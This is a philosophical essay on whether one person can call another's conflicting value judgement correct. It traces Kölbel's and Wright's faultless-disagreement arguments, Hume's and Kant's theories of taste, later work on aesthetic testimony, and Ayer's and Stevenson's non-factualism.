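# Whether a value judgement can be called correct by someone who judges otherwise

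## The question, and the argument that the answer is no

People often disagree about whether a novel is dull, a dish is delicious or eating meat is wrong. Philosophers study such disagreements in metaethics, which examines what moral judgements are and whether they can be true, and in aesthetics, which examines much the same questions about judgements of art and beauty. A narrower question within both fields is whether someone can call another person's value judgement correct while still judging otherwise herself. A short argument suggests that she cannot, though everyday talk suggests that she can. People say "Your opinion is as good as mine" about food and films, and they seem to mean it.

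In the example used here, Ana and Ben read a short story that ends before revealing whether a lost brother comes home. Ana judges the ending good, but Ben judges it bad because he thinks the writer avoided the hardest scene. Each has made a first-order verdict, which is a judgement that something is good, bad, right, wrong, beautiful or the like. If Ana then calls Ben's verdict correct or mistaken, she is judging his judgement of the ending.

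### Disliking what one judges good

Ana may dislike the ending and still judge it good. She wanted the brother home, the last page left her miserable, and she will never reread it. If Ben had also judged the ending good, Ana could call his verdict correct and still dislike the ending. That case is easy because her verdict, not her liking (a felt preference), has to fit with his.

Kölbel uses a case about painters in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) to show that liking something is different from giving a verdict on it. On Monday he believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and also that he prefers Matisse. On Tuesday he looks at more paintings. By Wednesday he thinks his first belief was false, because Matisse isn't better, but his second was true, because he did prefer Matisse on Monday. If "Matisse is better" only reported a preference, he could not think one belief false and the other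 true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, a belief is also defective if its content is false, while a desire or an imagining is not defective for that reason. So Ana's verdict on the ending might be mistaken in a way that her wish that the brother had come home is not.

The contested case is the one where the verdicts themselves conflict. Ana judges the ending good, Ben judges it bad, and Ana says that Ben's verdict is correct.

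### The argument, line by line

1. Ben judges that the ending is bad.
2. A verdict that the ending is bad is correct if and only if the ending is bad.
3. So if Ben's verdict is correct, the ending is bad.
4. Ana judges that the ending is not bad.
5. So Ana must, if she is consistent, deny that Ben's verdict is correct.

The fourth line treats "good" and "bad" as mutually exclusive verdicts on the ending as a whole. (An ending can have good prose and bad plotting, and Ana could agree with Ben about the plotting while still calling the ending good.) The last step is contraposition. If Ben's verdict being correct would mean that the ending is bad, and the ending is not bad, then his verdict is not correct. The conclusion is about what Ana can say given what she already thinks, and it does not show that Ben is wrong. With the names and verdicts swapped, the same five lines show that Ben cannot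 call Ana's verdict correct.

Mark Richard made the point in 2008 with an example about two cheeses, which Wright (2021) quotes with approval in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*. Someone who thinks Beaufort is a better cheese than Tome can also say it is true that Beaufort is better. If her friend thinks it isn't better, then in her view the friend has a false belief, and anyone with a false belief is mistaken about something. Richard adds that this reasoning is sound whatever the dispute is about.

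### Why the second line is hard to give up

The argument depends almost entirely on line 2, which Kölbel proves using two principles. The first, the equivalence schema, is that it is true that p if and only if p. The second, a norm on believing, is that it is a mistake to believe a proposition that is not true. Suppose Ana accepts both principles and thinks the ending isn't bad. By the schema, she must think it untrue that the ending is bad, and by the norm, she must then think Ben mistaken.

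Deflationism supports the schema in its strongest form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), deflationists hold that calling it true that snow is white is in some strong sense equivalent to saying that snow is white, and that nothing else significant can be said about the truth of that claim. If "correct" works the same way, someone who says "it is correct to judge that p" says no more than "p". So when Ana calls Ben's verdict correct, she is saying that the ending is bad, and she contradicts herself outright.

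Moving from "true" to "correct" is a further step, and one might object to it because the words are not synonyms. As Fassio (2011) notes, following Ralph Wedgwood, to call a state of mind correct is to say that the person in it has got things right. "Correct" therefore applies to judgings, while "true" applies to propositions. But this difference doesn't help Ana, because someone who judges the ending bad gets things right only if the ending is bad.

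She can't escape by rejecting deflationism either. Philosophers who think truth has a deeper nature, such as correspondence to facts, also accept the equivalence schema and deny only that it is a complete account of truth. A realist about value, who thinks there are facts about endings that verdicts can match or fail to match, will find line 2 close to a platitude. Kölbel's "unmitigated" realist accepts the whole proof and says that one party to any such dispute is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which.

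Non-factualism, whose main form is expressivism, is the view that verdicts express attitudes or plans and do not, at bottom, describe facts. Many who hold it today let verdicts be true in the deflationary sense but not in any more robust sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* reports. If verdicts are true only in this thin sense, the argument may not apply to them. Kölbel answers with a version of the argument that does not use the word "true". It needs only the principle that if not-p, then it is a mistake to judge that p. An expressivist who wants verdicts to contradict one another, so that Ana and Ben can really disagree, will find that principle very hard to reject.

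### Onlookers and parties

The conclusion seems wrong because it conflicts with what many people believe about matters of taste, which Wright (2006) calls the Ordinary View in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*. In his example, a friend finds stewed rhubarb delicious and Wright finds it disagreeable. On the Ordinary View, their attitudes are incompatible, neither need be mistaken or otherwise at fault, and both may rationally keep their opinions even after they see that the dispute will persist.

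Wright then shows that the first two of these claims cannot both be true. Suppose that rhubarb is delicious. Then Wright is mistaken. But we are assuming that nobody is mistaken, so rhubarb isn't delicious. In that case his friend is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption.

Wright's first remedy was to point out that, strictly, this argument proves only that it is not the case that neither man is mistaken. Concluding that one of them is mistaken takes a further step, which classical logic allows but intuitionistic logic, a weaker system first devised for mathematics, does not. Wright argued that this step is unwarranted in matters of taste, because nothing guarantees that each such dispute has a winner. A bystander could therefore agree that the two opinions can't both be right and still decline to say that either man is mistaken. Kölbel thought this was little comfort, because when a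 realist insists that one of the men is wrong, the intuitionist can't deny it and can only keep quiet.

Ana, though, has taken a view, and her five lines never use the disputed step. Wright came to see this as a serious objection to his own proposal. In the 2021 paper he adds a requirement, which he calls Parity, that the people in the dispute, and not only onlookers, must be able to see it as faultless and say so. He accepts that his intuitionistic proposal does not seem able to meet it. Parity is very nearly what Ana wants when she calls Ben's verdict correct, which is why the argument about her is harder to avoid than the argument about the two of them.

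### Other good things to say about a verdict

The argument requires a correctness norm, which is a standard by which a verdict counts as right or mistaken, and not merely as sincere, reasonable or popular. When Ana says "Ben's right too", she may mean something milder. She may mean that Ben is sincere, or that he has read the story twice, with care, and has reasons that a sensible person would respect. None of this makes his verdict correct in the sense the argument requires.

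Philosophers who write about belief routinely keep these assessments apart. According to Steglich-Petersen (2013), a belief is correct if it is true, justified if the evidence behind it is strong enough, and rational if it coheres with the believer's other beliefs. Whiting, in *Should I Believe the Truth?*, describes one person who rationally but incorrectly believes something false on good evidence, and another who correctly but irrationally believes something true on little or no evidence. Wright gives the example of Mr. Magoo, who can barely see the crossing but happens to be right that no traffic is coming. So Ana can praise the way Ben reached his verdict without endorsing the verdict, and she could also endorse a verdict that someone reached by tossing a coin.

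Whiting separates correctness from obligation as well. Moving a rook horizontally is correct in chess even when a player ought to move something else. To call a verdict correct is to say that it meets a standard and is free from error, so Ana need not think that Ben has any duty to form opinions about endings.

Much of what passes for tolerance in moral disputes requires only the milder assessments. Suppose that Ana and Ben disagree about whether eating meat is permissible. Hu (2020) describes a group of philosophers for whom such a dispute is faultless in the sense that both people follow the norms for forming beliefs, though one of them must believe something false. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* (2013) also takes this view, and defends the claim that a moral realist can accept faultless disagreements, provided that "faultless" has this epistemic meaning. Ana can therefore call Ben blameless,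 but she will still think his verdict is wrong.

Wright and Kölbel raise doubts about this position. Wright points out that if one of two blameless people has a false belief, each has to wonder whether it is his, and it is then unclear why either may go on as before. Kölbel asks in what sense a method could be flawless if both people had all the relevant evidence and reasoned without error, yet one of them still ended up with a falsehood. These worries are fair about taste, but they have less force where evidence is hard to weigh and honest people often get things wrong, as in much of ethics.

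That leaves "correct by Ben's own lights", which is the easiest to confuse with "correct". If Ben holds that a story should include the scene it has been building towards, Ana can agree that "bad" is the right verdict by that standard. She has then said how the verdict relates to the standard, but she hasn't judged the ending herself. Ordinary speakers treat the two claims differently. Wright observes that people who call something "delicious" fall back on "well, by my standards" when they have trouble defending the plain claim. This retreat would make no sense if the plain claim had already meant that.

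### What Ana can still say

The argument applies only when Ana rejects a specific verdict. She can say "Some verdict of mine may be wrong" without contradicting anything she holds. She can also say that Ben was right last year about a story if she has since changed her mind about it.

"Ben is often right where we differ" is also safe, but for a different reason. Deflationists think the main use of the word "true" is to generalise over claims that the speaker doesn't spell out. "Everything Smith says is true" endorses all of Smith's claims without repeating any of them. In the same way, Ana can credit Ben with a good record without naming a case, so line 2 has no particular p to apply to. If she names the ending as one of the cases, line 2 applies. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, draws the boundary in the same place.

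Even the general concession limits how confident Ana can be. Suppose she and Ben have differed over forty endings, and she thinks Ben was right about ten of them but can't say which. She can then be only about three-quarters confident, on average, in her own forty verdicts. If she asserted all forty and also asserted that Ben was right about some, her assertions couldn't all be true, though most people would forgive her, as they forgive an author who stands by every sentence of her book and apologises in the preface for the errors that remain. If she thought Ben was right about thirty, it would be hard to see why she hadn't adopted his verdict on most of them. Wright makes this pressure the test of a genuine disagreement, in which each party, if rational, takes a reason to think the other is judging correctly as a reason to think herself mistaken.

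### Three strengths of separability

How far, then, can a correctness norm stand apart from the verdicts of the person who applies it? Call that independence separability. It comes in three strengths, a division that none of the authors above draws in these terms:

- Ana can allow that she may be mistaken.
- Ana can call a particular verdict correct while rejecting it.
- Ana can state the standard without relying on her own verdicts.

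The argument is only against the claim that Ana can call a particular verdict correct while rejecting it. Being able to state the standard independently would not restore that claim, as an example of Wright's shows. Two diners disagree about what a 12 per cent tip comes to. Either can state the standard without consulting her own answer (multiply the bill by 0.12), but neither can call the other's figure correct while keeping a different one. If anyone had an independent standard for endings, Ana could use it to check her verdict against Ben's, but she could not keep her verdict if the check went against it.

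Anyone who wants more for Ana has to reject a line of the argument. One way is to adopt relationalism, the view that a verdict is correct only relative to a judge, a standard or a community. Ben's verdict can then be correct for Ben, and line 2 is false or incomplete as it stands. On this view, "correct" works rather like "legal", which doesn't specify where something is legal. Some versions treat truth in the same way.

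Another way is to deny that Ana rejects the same proposition that Ben affirms. Under the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on disagreement, two people disagree when they take different attitudes to the same proposition. So if Ana and Ben have no proposition in common, she may call his verdict correct, but she doesn't disagree with him.

Another option is to accept the argument and settle for the weakest position, which is to admit that one may be mistaken. One can then try to explain what that admission means for someone who can only check her judgements against her other judgements.

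## Hume and Kant on taste, 1757–1790, and what later writers built on them

Ana admits that she may be mistaken about the ending. If her verdict only registered the pleasure she felt on the last page, she could lie about the pleasure or misremember it, but the verdict itself could never be wrong. Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar predicament in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain private sensation, but he has no way to check that today's sensation is the same kind as last week's, except that it seems so to him. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concluded that "right" has no use in such a case. So if Ana's verdict is to be correct or mistaken, being right about the ending must take more than thinking it good.

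David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), and Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), both tried to explain what makes a judgement of taste correct. Both thought that beauty depends on how people respond to things, so neither could simply say that a verdict is wrong whenever it fails to match a fact about the work itself.

### Hume's two kinds of common sense

Hume starts from two conflicting popular opinions. The first, expressed in the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes, is that feelings can't be wrong. If a thousand people hold different opinions on a matter of fact, only one opinion is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object are all correct, because no feeling represents anything in the object. On this view, looking for real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter, and people should keep to their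 own taste and leave other people's alone.

The second opinion is that some tastes are absurd. Anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would seem to be claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. People remember that all tastes are equal when two works are close in merit, and forget it when they are far apart. (Hume's other example has aged badly. He thought it just as absurd to rank Bunyan with Addison, and many readers would now put Bunyan first.)

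Hume accepts the first opinion's premise, that beauty belongs to feeling and isn't a quality in objects, but rejects its conclusion. He argues that some qualities in objects naturally produce that feeling, and that a person in poor condition may fail to have it. A man with a fever doesn't insist that his palate can judge flavours. We call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight a thing's true colour, even if we think colour exists only in the senses. On this account, Ana's feeling about the ending can't be false, but it can be the wrong feeling to judge by.

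The rules of good writing have the same basis. Hume takes them to be general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages, and his best evidence of a work's merit is lasting admiration, such as Homer has received for two thousand years. If readers enjoy something that breaks the rules, the rules are wrong. He also warns that agreement on the rules may be merely verbal. Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation because the words already imply praise and blame, but critics disagree about which works have these qualities, so a standard useful to Ana and Ben has to settle particular cases.

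### The key in the barrel

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* to show how a judge can miss something. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen give their opinion of a barrel of wine. Both call it good, apart from a slight taste of leather, according to one, and of iron, according to the other. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume calls their ability delicacy, meaning senses fine enough to let nothing escape and exact enough to pick out every ingredient.

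The key shows that leather and iron were in the wine, but not that they made it worse, which was the part of the verdict that concerned value. Hume fills this gap with the rules of art, which he compares to the key. To answer a bad critic, one states a principle, illustrates it with examples whose effect the critic admits from his own taste, and then shows that it also applies to the present case, where he felt nothing. The critic must then conclude that the fault lies in himself.

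Ben could try this on Ana. He gets her to agree that two other stories fail because their writers skip the scene that everything has led up to, then shows her that this story's writer does the same. If she can't find a relevant difference, she has good reason to think she missed a flaw. Ben has used her own verdicts in two clear cases to correct her verdict in an unclear one. This is one way someone who can check her judgements only against each other may still find out that she was wrong. The method fails if Ana admires the other two stories as well.

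Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, although it would have been harder to prove. A judgement can therefore be correct even if the person making it can't convince those who laugh at it.

### The true judges and their differences

Hume identifies a true judge by five marks, which are delicacy, good sense, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. For Hume, practice includes going through an important work more than once, because a first reading brings "a flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses the judge's feeling about it.

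Hume's standard of taste is what the critics he considers qualified agree on. *Legislating Taste* (Walden 2023) quotes the phrase that most later discussion starts from, that the "joint verdict" of such critics is the true standard of taste and beauty. But scholars disagree about what Hume's standard is. *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste* (Friday 1998) points out that his essay hints at several candidates, including a set of rules, a decision, an ideal spectator and the test of time, while implying throughout that there is only one.

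Hume doesn't expect his judges to agree about everything. He thinks no standard can settle differences that come from people's temperaments or from the customs of their time and country. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being mistaken at any point. If Ana and Ben differ only because she is young and he is not, neither is to blame.

This comes close to the faultless disagreement that Ana would like to have with Ben, but Hume is only excusing a preference among good works, much as one excuses a choice of friends. The man who turns from Ovid to Tacitus has changed his favourite, and can still think that both wrote well. Hume doesn't claim that "the ending is good" and "the ending is bad" could both be correct. He is stricter still about morals, and thinks a reader who is confident of his moral standard shouldn't bend it to please any writer.

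### Is the standard circular?

An old objection to Hume is that he argues in a circle. Good works are those that good judges approve of, and we can recognise good judges only by their approval of good works. If so, Ana would have to decide whether the ending is good before she could tell whether Ben is a good judge of it.

Hume's defenders reply that one can check for the marks of a good critic separately from the critic's verdict, and Hume himself held that whether a person has them is a question of fact and not of feeling. Ben can find out how many short stories Ana has read, whether she read this one twice, and whether the author is a friend of hers. He could also test how well she notices detail by altering a few sentences and seeing whether she spots the changes. He can do all this without agreeing with her about the ending, and similar checks would work on the language models that researchers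 have recently cast as Hume's ideal critics.

The reply is weakest on delicacy. Ana might notice every altered sentence and still not notice that one of them is ugly. Hume thinks the best test of delicacy of taste in the full sense is to appeal to models and principles on which nations and ages have agreed. But someone had to judge those models good, and Hume sets aside admiration that comes from authority or prejudice and blame that comes from envy. The test is therefore circular, but it draws on so many people's verdicts that the circularity is harmless for most purposes. Ana can assess Ben's credentials without relying on her verdict about the ending or any other verdict of her own, although she must rely on somebody's. This gives her most of the third strength of separability, the ability to state the standard without drawing on her own verdicts.

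Walden asks whether the critics' verdicts make a work good or only detect a quality it already has, and the answer affects how much the circle matters. He reads Hume in the second way, because delicacy is a power to detect real things such as the key in the wine cask, but he notes that Stanley Cavell and Paul Guyer give the critics a part in creating the standard. If the critics only detect quality, their verdicts are evidence of it, and we may identify good evidence by its track record without any vicious circle. But something other than their verdicts must then be the standard, and Hume has already denied that beauty is in the object. If the critics create the standard, it depends on who counts as a critic, and the circle becomes a serious problem.

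### Why care what the judges enjoy?

In 2002 the philosopher of art Jerrold Levinson asked why, even if Hume can identify his true judges, anyone else should care what they enjoy. Ana enjoys the ending. If she isn't a true judge and doesn't want to become one, she may see their dislike of it as a fact only about them.

Levinson's own answer was, roughly, that works which have lasted across periods and cultures have shown they can reward people who learn to appreciate them. Ideal critics appreciate such works best, so their preferences can guide Ana to experiences more worth having than her present ones. This gives her a good reason to read what they recommend, but less clearly a reason to call her verdict mistaken, because a person can pass up a greater pleasure without making an error.

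If Ana accepts Hume's standard, she can easily admit that she may be wrong, but once she learns that the joint verdict is "bad", she can't go on judging the ending good. Hume therefore doesn't secure the second strength of separability, on which she could call a particular verdict correct while rejecting it. She may still enjoy the ending. Likewise, when Hume's bad critic accepts that he lacks delicacy, he changes his verdict but still doesn't feel the blemish.

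### Kant's demand for agreement

Kant distinguishes the agreeable from the beautiful. If one person finds the smell of a flower agreeable and another gets a headache from it, neither can demand that the other agree. But Kant thinks that a person who calls the flower beautiful claims that everyone should take delight in it, whether or not he expects them to. Collins, in *A Norm of Aesthetic Assertion and Its Semantic (In)Significance*, quotes a passage in which Kant says that such a person demands agreement even if he has not often met with it. Kant also thought that giving everyone his own taste in beauty would amount to there being no taste at all, which is close to what Wittgenstein later concluded about "right".

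Kant holds that a judgement of taste demands everyone's agreement but can't be proved by other people's opinions or by the rules of criticism. A hundred people praising a poem can't make a man who dislikes it find it beautiful. If a poet cites famous critics to show that his poem must be beautiful, Kant would stop his ears, and would sooner suppose that the rules are wrong or don't apply. Similarly, he says, if someone listed a dish's ingredients and he liked each of them, he would still have to taste the dish to judge it.

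Kant gives the example of a young poet who remains convinced that his poem is beautiful, although the public and his friends disagree. The poet may change the poem to win their approval without thinking that they are right. He gives up his old verdict only later, of his own accord, when practice has sharpened his judgement. If he had let other people's judgements decide his own, he would have given up the autonomy that Kant thinks taste requires. He can still learn from other writers, whose examples help him to look for the sources of good work in himself.

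Kant mentions Hume's remark that critics can reason more plausibly than cooks, and replies that they share the same fate. The two philosophers are closer than this suggests, because Hume also lets pleasure overturn a rule. Ana can refuse to listen when Ben cites a principle about skipped scenes, but if she condemned two other stories for skipping a scene, she has to explain how this one differs or reconsider her judgement of those two. Both philosophers could accept this. They disagree about whether she may call the ending bad before she has felt it to be bad.

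What entitles Ana to demand Ben's agreement, if she has no proof? Walden sets out one reading of Kant's answer in steps. A person judges a thing beautiful when, in favourable conditions, it produces a certain state of mind in her, which for Kant is pleasure in the free play of imagination and understanding. She may presuppose that this capacity works alike in everyone. So if the ending produces that state in her, she may infer that it would also produce it in Ben in favourable conditions, and may expect him to agree. (Later researchers have run surveys to find out whether people share Kant's assumption that such judgements claim everyone's agreement.)

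Walden doubts that the demand rests on similar minds. He imagines a long conversation about *The Marriage of Figaro* with someone who proves to be a sensitive judge of opera and then says that Salieri's *Tarare* is equally great. If he then learned that her brain works quite differently from his, the common-sense argument implies that her opinion should at once lose its claim on him. Walden thinks it wouldn't, because she has earned her standing in the conversation. He proposes instead that an aesthetic judgement is like a motion before a legislature, proposing that everyone agree to count a certain experience as aesthetic. On this view, Ana owes Ben a response to his motion and can respect his standing to make it, but she will still vote against it.

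Kant allows that Ana can be mistaken, because she may believe that anybody could share her pleasure when it really comes from something peculiar to her. If the ending moves her because she has lost a brother, she can't demand that Ben feel the same. Collins argues that discovering such a cause takes away her standing to make the judgement but doesn't show that the ending is bad. This is the first strength of separability, though the mistake is about the source of her pleasure rather than the ending. Kant offers less than Hume on the third strength, because Ana can say in general terms what a judgement of beauty requires but can apply that standard to this ending only through her own pleasure. Since she demands Ben's agreement, she can't also call his opposing verdict correct.

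### What the critics' dissent can do

Kant says that other people's dissent may rightly make us suspicious of our own judgement but can never convince us that it is wrong. In *Speculative Aesthetic Expressivism*, Robson and Sinclair (2022) divide this thought into three norms. Suppose that several critics, all as competent as Ana, tell her that the ending is bad and give no reasons. Autonomy forbids her to adopt their verdict on their word alone. Doubt allows her to become less confident in her own verdict, and Re-examine allows her to read the story again.

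Doubt and Autonomy are an odd combination. If Ana thought that Saturn was closer to the Sun than Jupiter, she could drop that belief and adopt the opposite one because astronomers told her to. If she thinks Lego is fun, she needn't doubt it when somebody disagrees. The ending seems to fall between these cases. Robson and Sinclair allow that Doubt may lead her to give up her verdict and have none, but Autonomy forbids her to adopt the opposite verdict because others hold it. They don't claim that these norms are genuine, and Robson has argued elsewhere that some of them aren't.

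Richard Wollheim's acquaintance principle is the best-known statement of the idea behind Autonomy. It holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects and can't pass from one person to another "except within very narrow limits" (quoted in Fileva 2023, *My Delicate Taste*). Robert Hopkins distinguished two possible explanations for this. On the first, which he calls unavailability, another person's word can't give Ana aesthetic knowledge at all. On the second, unusability, it could, but some further norm forbids her to form a belief in that way. The norm he suggests is that nobody has a right to an aesthetic belief without grasping the aesthetic grounds for it.

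If knowledge is unavailable, Ana can't learn from the critics that the ending is bad, however good they are. If it is merely unusable, they may have given her everything she needs in order to know that it is bad, but she would break a rule by using it. Neither explanation lets her call their verdict correct while keeping her own.

Fileva rejects both, and her main example comes from a novel by Rebecca West. Miss Beevor, a poor violin teacher, believes that her pupil Cordelia is a genius, but when Cordelia auditions for Hans Fechter, a famous teacher, he finds her playing dreadful. Fileva thinks that a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would accept that Cordelia is no genius because a better judge has said so. She also points out that we can know there are great poems in Chinese without having read any, and, following Brian Laetz, that a photograph is enough to show that Audrey Hepburn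 was beautiful. Fileva admits that the photograph is a weaker example, since it shows how Hepburn looked and leaves the viewer to judge.

She concludes that aesthetic testimony works like expert testimony and unlike ordinary reports. I would take a stranger's word that it is raining, but I would trust my own eyes if I looked out and saw that it wasn't. With music, by contrast, we have no good reason to rely on a stranger picked at random, but we can defer to someone we know to be a better judge, even against our own inclination. The case for deferring is convincing when the gap in competence is as wide as the one between Fechter and Miss Beevor. It helps much less with Ana and Ben, who have read the same story with equal care. It also assumes that we can sometimes tell who the better judge is, which Hume's marks were supposed to make possible.

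### An expressivist explanation

Non-factualists may be able to explain why Ana can't adopt the critics' verdict as her own. If calling the ending good expresses her response to it, the critics can't give her that response by telling her about theirs. But Robson and Sinclair point out that on the simplest versions of this idea, which treat her verdict like a grunt of pleasure, there would be nothing in it for her to doubt.

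A better version treats the verdict as a lasting disposition to respond in a certain way, together with a disposition to demand the same response from everyone. The critics' dissent is then some evidence that not everyone can share Ana's response, which gives her a reason to be less confident and to read the story again. Hopkins saw that this success leads to trouble, and set out the problem in an argument that runs as follows for Ana:

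1. Ana and the critics disagree about whether the ending is good.
2. One side is at fault.
3. The critics outnumber her, they are equally competent, and they have all read the story in the same way.
4. So she is probably the one at fault.
5. So the ending is probably not good.

If Ana may reason like this, she may adopt the critics' verdict on their word, and Autonomy is false. Cain Todd replied by giving up the second line. He argued that Ana invites others to share her response but doesn't demand it, so several incompatible judgements of the ending may all be appropriate. But if nobody is at fault, the critics' dissent gives her no reason to doubt herself, and Doubt is no longer explained.

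Robson and Sinclair try to keep all three norms by asking what the practice of talking about art is for. They hypothesise that it helps people find, refine and sustain responses that they can share and that each has had at first hand. They imagine Arthur, who thought Holst's *The Planets* beautiful until musicologists told him it was overwrought. If he now repeats their verdict, he can't explain what is overwrought about it or how another piece might avoid the fault, and can only tell people to ask the musicologists. His borrowed verdict is therefore a poor basis for a shared response. But if Arthur ignored the musicologists entirely, he would never find out whether he could come to hear the piece as they do.

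This lets them replace Hopkins's second line with a conditional. If Ana and the critics could come to share a response, one side is at fault, and if they never could, neither is. Ana doesn't know which is true, so she should proceed as if someone is at fault, probably herself, because otherwise she would miss the chance of finding common ground.

The account explains Doubt well, but it explains Autonomy less well. If Ana became certain that she and the critics could come to share a response, Hopkins's second line would hold unconditionally, and the rest of his argument would still follow. Robson and Sinclair can still say that a borrowed verdict would serve the practice badly. That is a reason for Ana not to recommend the verdict to others, but it doesn't show that she lacks grounds for believing the ending is bad.

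On separability, these later writers give Ana a way to admit that she may be wrong and a way to describe the standard without drawing on her verdicts, although she could find out what it requires of this ending only by talking to people and rereading. They also come closer than Hume or Kant to giving her what she wanted to say about Ben. If the two of them could never share a response, she can say that he is not at fault. But calling his verdict correct would go further, because on an expressivist view she would be expressing a response to the ending that she doesn't have.

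### A norm on what one may say

Collins instead argues that aesthetic verdicts are distinctive because of the rules for asserting them. A norm of assertion is a condition a speaker must meet to assert something properly. Timothy Williamson, for example, proposes that one may assert only what one knows. Collins allows that some general norm like this applies to aesthetic assertions, but adds a special one. A speaker may assert that a thing is beautiful only if she takes pleasure in her own experience of it and the pleasure doesn't come from anything peculiar to her, so that she can commend the judgement to everyone.

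In one example, Smith says that the film *Tokyo Story* is beautiful, but he hasn't seen it and got his opinion from critics' polls. Collins thinks that what Smith said is true but that he had no business saying it. Nobody could have objected if Smith had said that the film was "apparently" beautiful. Other subjects have no such rule. People may state mathematical theorems that they can't prove, for example. Briesen, in *A linguistic specification of aesthetic judgments*, makes the same point with a friend's new bicycle. If she tells me that it is yellow and elegant, I can pass on the colour as a fact, but I can't call the bicycle elegant until I have seen it.

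Collins argues that the experience is not part of what "beautiful" means, mainly by comparing the word with "tasty". Many philosophers of language think that "tasty" has a hidden place for a judge, because "tasty to me" sounds natural, and that "beautiful" lacks one, because "beautiful for me" sounds strange. Collins finds both phrases strange when nobody else's opinion is at issue, and both natural in reply to someone who disagrees. He thinks "to me" and "for me" signal a contrast with another person rather than spell out a hidden part of the meaning. If the two words behave alike in this respect, their meanings can't explain why we demand agreement about beauty and not about ice cream, but a norm of assertion might.

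The evidence is mostly judgements about which sentences sound odd, and competent speakers differ. Collins reports that Alex Silk sees nothing wrong with calling the Botticellis beautiful and adding that one hasn't seen them. Timothy Sundell describes an exchange where one person calls *Titanic* terrible, another says that to her it is beautiful, and the first replies "Fair enough". Sundell concludes that the demand for agreement is optional. Collins answers that "Fair enough" may only mean that the speaker doesn't want an argument, which is understandable when neither person has an easy way to settle one. That is plausible, but it would be hard to tell from the conversation alone whether Sundell or Collins is right.

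The rule about first-hand experience is easier to defend if it applies only to assertion. According to Briesen, philosophers on all sides of the testimony debate accept it in that form but disagree about whether anything follows for belief. Fileva thinks nothing does. Miss Beevor would mislead people if she announced that Cordelia's playing was mediocre, as though she had heard it herself, but she could report that Fechter thinks so and that she believes him.

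This makes room for something that sounds very like the second strength of separability. Collins observes that one can agree with what a speaker says while challenging his right to say it. Ana might similarly come to believe the critics without being able to speak as they do, and tell Ben, "I expect they're right that it's bad, but I can't see it." She has stopped rejecting their verdict, though she seems to be calling it correct and rejecting it at once. She now believes that the ending is bad, but it still strikes her as good when she reads it, much as a straight stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows better. If she went on judging the ending good, the five-line argument would apply to her as before, because Collins keeps truth as a condition on aesthetic assertion. Kant's young poet is in that position, since he still judges his poem beautiful and so has to think that his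 friends are wrong.

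## Correctness as agreement: non-factualists and their critics, 1936–1998

Kant's young poet does not have to think his friends are wrong unless his verdict and theirs can be true or false. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the English philosopher A. J. Ayer denied that such verdicts can be either. He held that a sentence describes the world only if some possible observation would bear on its truth, and that no observation could bear on a pure judgement of value.

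### Ayer: nothing to be correct about

On Ayer's account, if I tell a man that he acted wrongly in stealing some money, I state only that he stole it. The word "wrongly" adds only what a tone of horror would. If I say "Stealing money is wrong," I state nothing and might as well write "Stealing money!!" Ayer took the same view of beauty. A critic points out features of a work and expresses his feelings about them, hoping that readers will share those feelings, but only his descriptions of the work can be true or false.

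Ana and Ben therefore feel differently about the ending, and may quarrel over it, but they don't contradict each other. Ayer concluded that there is "plainly no sense in asking which of us is in the right". This stops the five-line argument at its second line, because Ben's verdict isn't the sort of thing that could be correct. Ana no longer has to call him mistaken, but she can't call him correct either. She can wonder whether she is wrong about what happens in the ending, but not whether her verdict on it is wrong. Ayer thought religious assertions, too, could be neither valid nor invalid, and he offered this to believers and moralists as a comfort.

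Ayer distinguished his view from subjectivism, on which a verdict reports the speaker's feelings. If Ana's remark "The ending is good" meant "I approve of the ending", Ben could contradict her by saying "No, you don't." Ayer thought that this reply would misunderstand her, because she had expressed her approval without making any claim about it. He also noticed that a man who admits to approving of some bad things doesn't contradict himself, but he would if "bad" meant "disapproved of by me".

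G. E. Moore had objected that subjectivism makes it impossible to argue about value. If one man says that thrift is a virtue and another that it is a vice, then on the subjectivist view each may be truly reporting his own feelings. Ayer admitted that his theory also rules out such arguments, but replied that they never happen. We argue about people's motives or the effects of their actions, and expect agreement on the facts to bring agreement in attitude. When it doesn't, we say that our opponent has an undeveloped moral sense, which Ayer regarded as abuse. He challenged anyone who doubted this to invent an argument about value that wasn't really about fact or logic.

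This challenge is hard to meet. When Ben reminds Ana that she condemned two other stories for skipping a scene, Ayer can say that Ben is asking her to be consistent, which is a matter of logic. But Ana thinks Ben's verdict conflicts with hers before either of them has argued for anything, and Ayer has little to say about that conflict.

### Stevenson: disagreement in attitude

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson agreed that moral words express attitudes, and tried to explain how moral claims can conflict. On his view, as Suikkanen recounts in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, conflicting moral claims show a clash of attitudes rather than of opinions, like a disagreement about which film to see tonight. Two friends may agree on every fact about both films and still disagree, because they can't both have their way. Similarly, Ana is for the ending and Ben is against it,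 so they can disagree even if he believes nothing that she doesn't.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson also thought that even the most general moral terms could have a descriptive meaning alongside the emotive one. When Ana calls the ending good, she might be saying that it is restrained and expressing approval of restraint. Ben could then deny that the ending is restrained, or agree that it is but dislike restraint.

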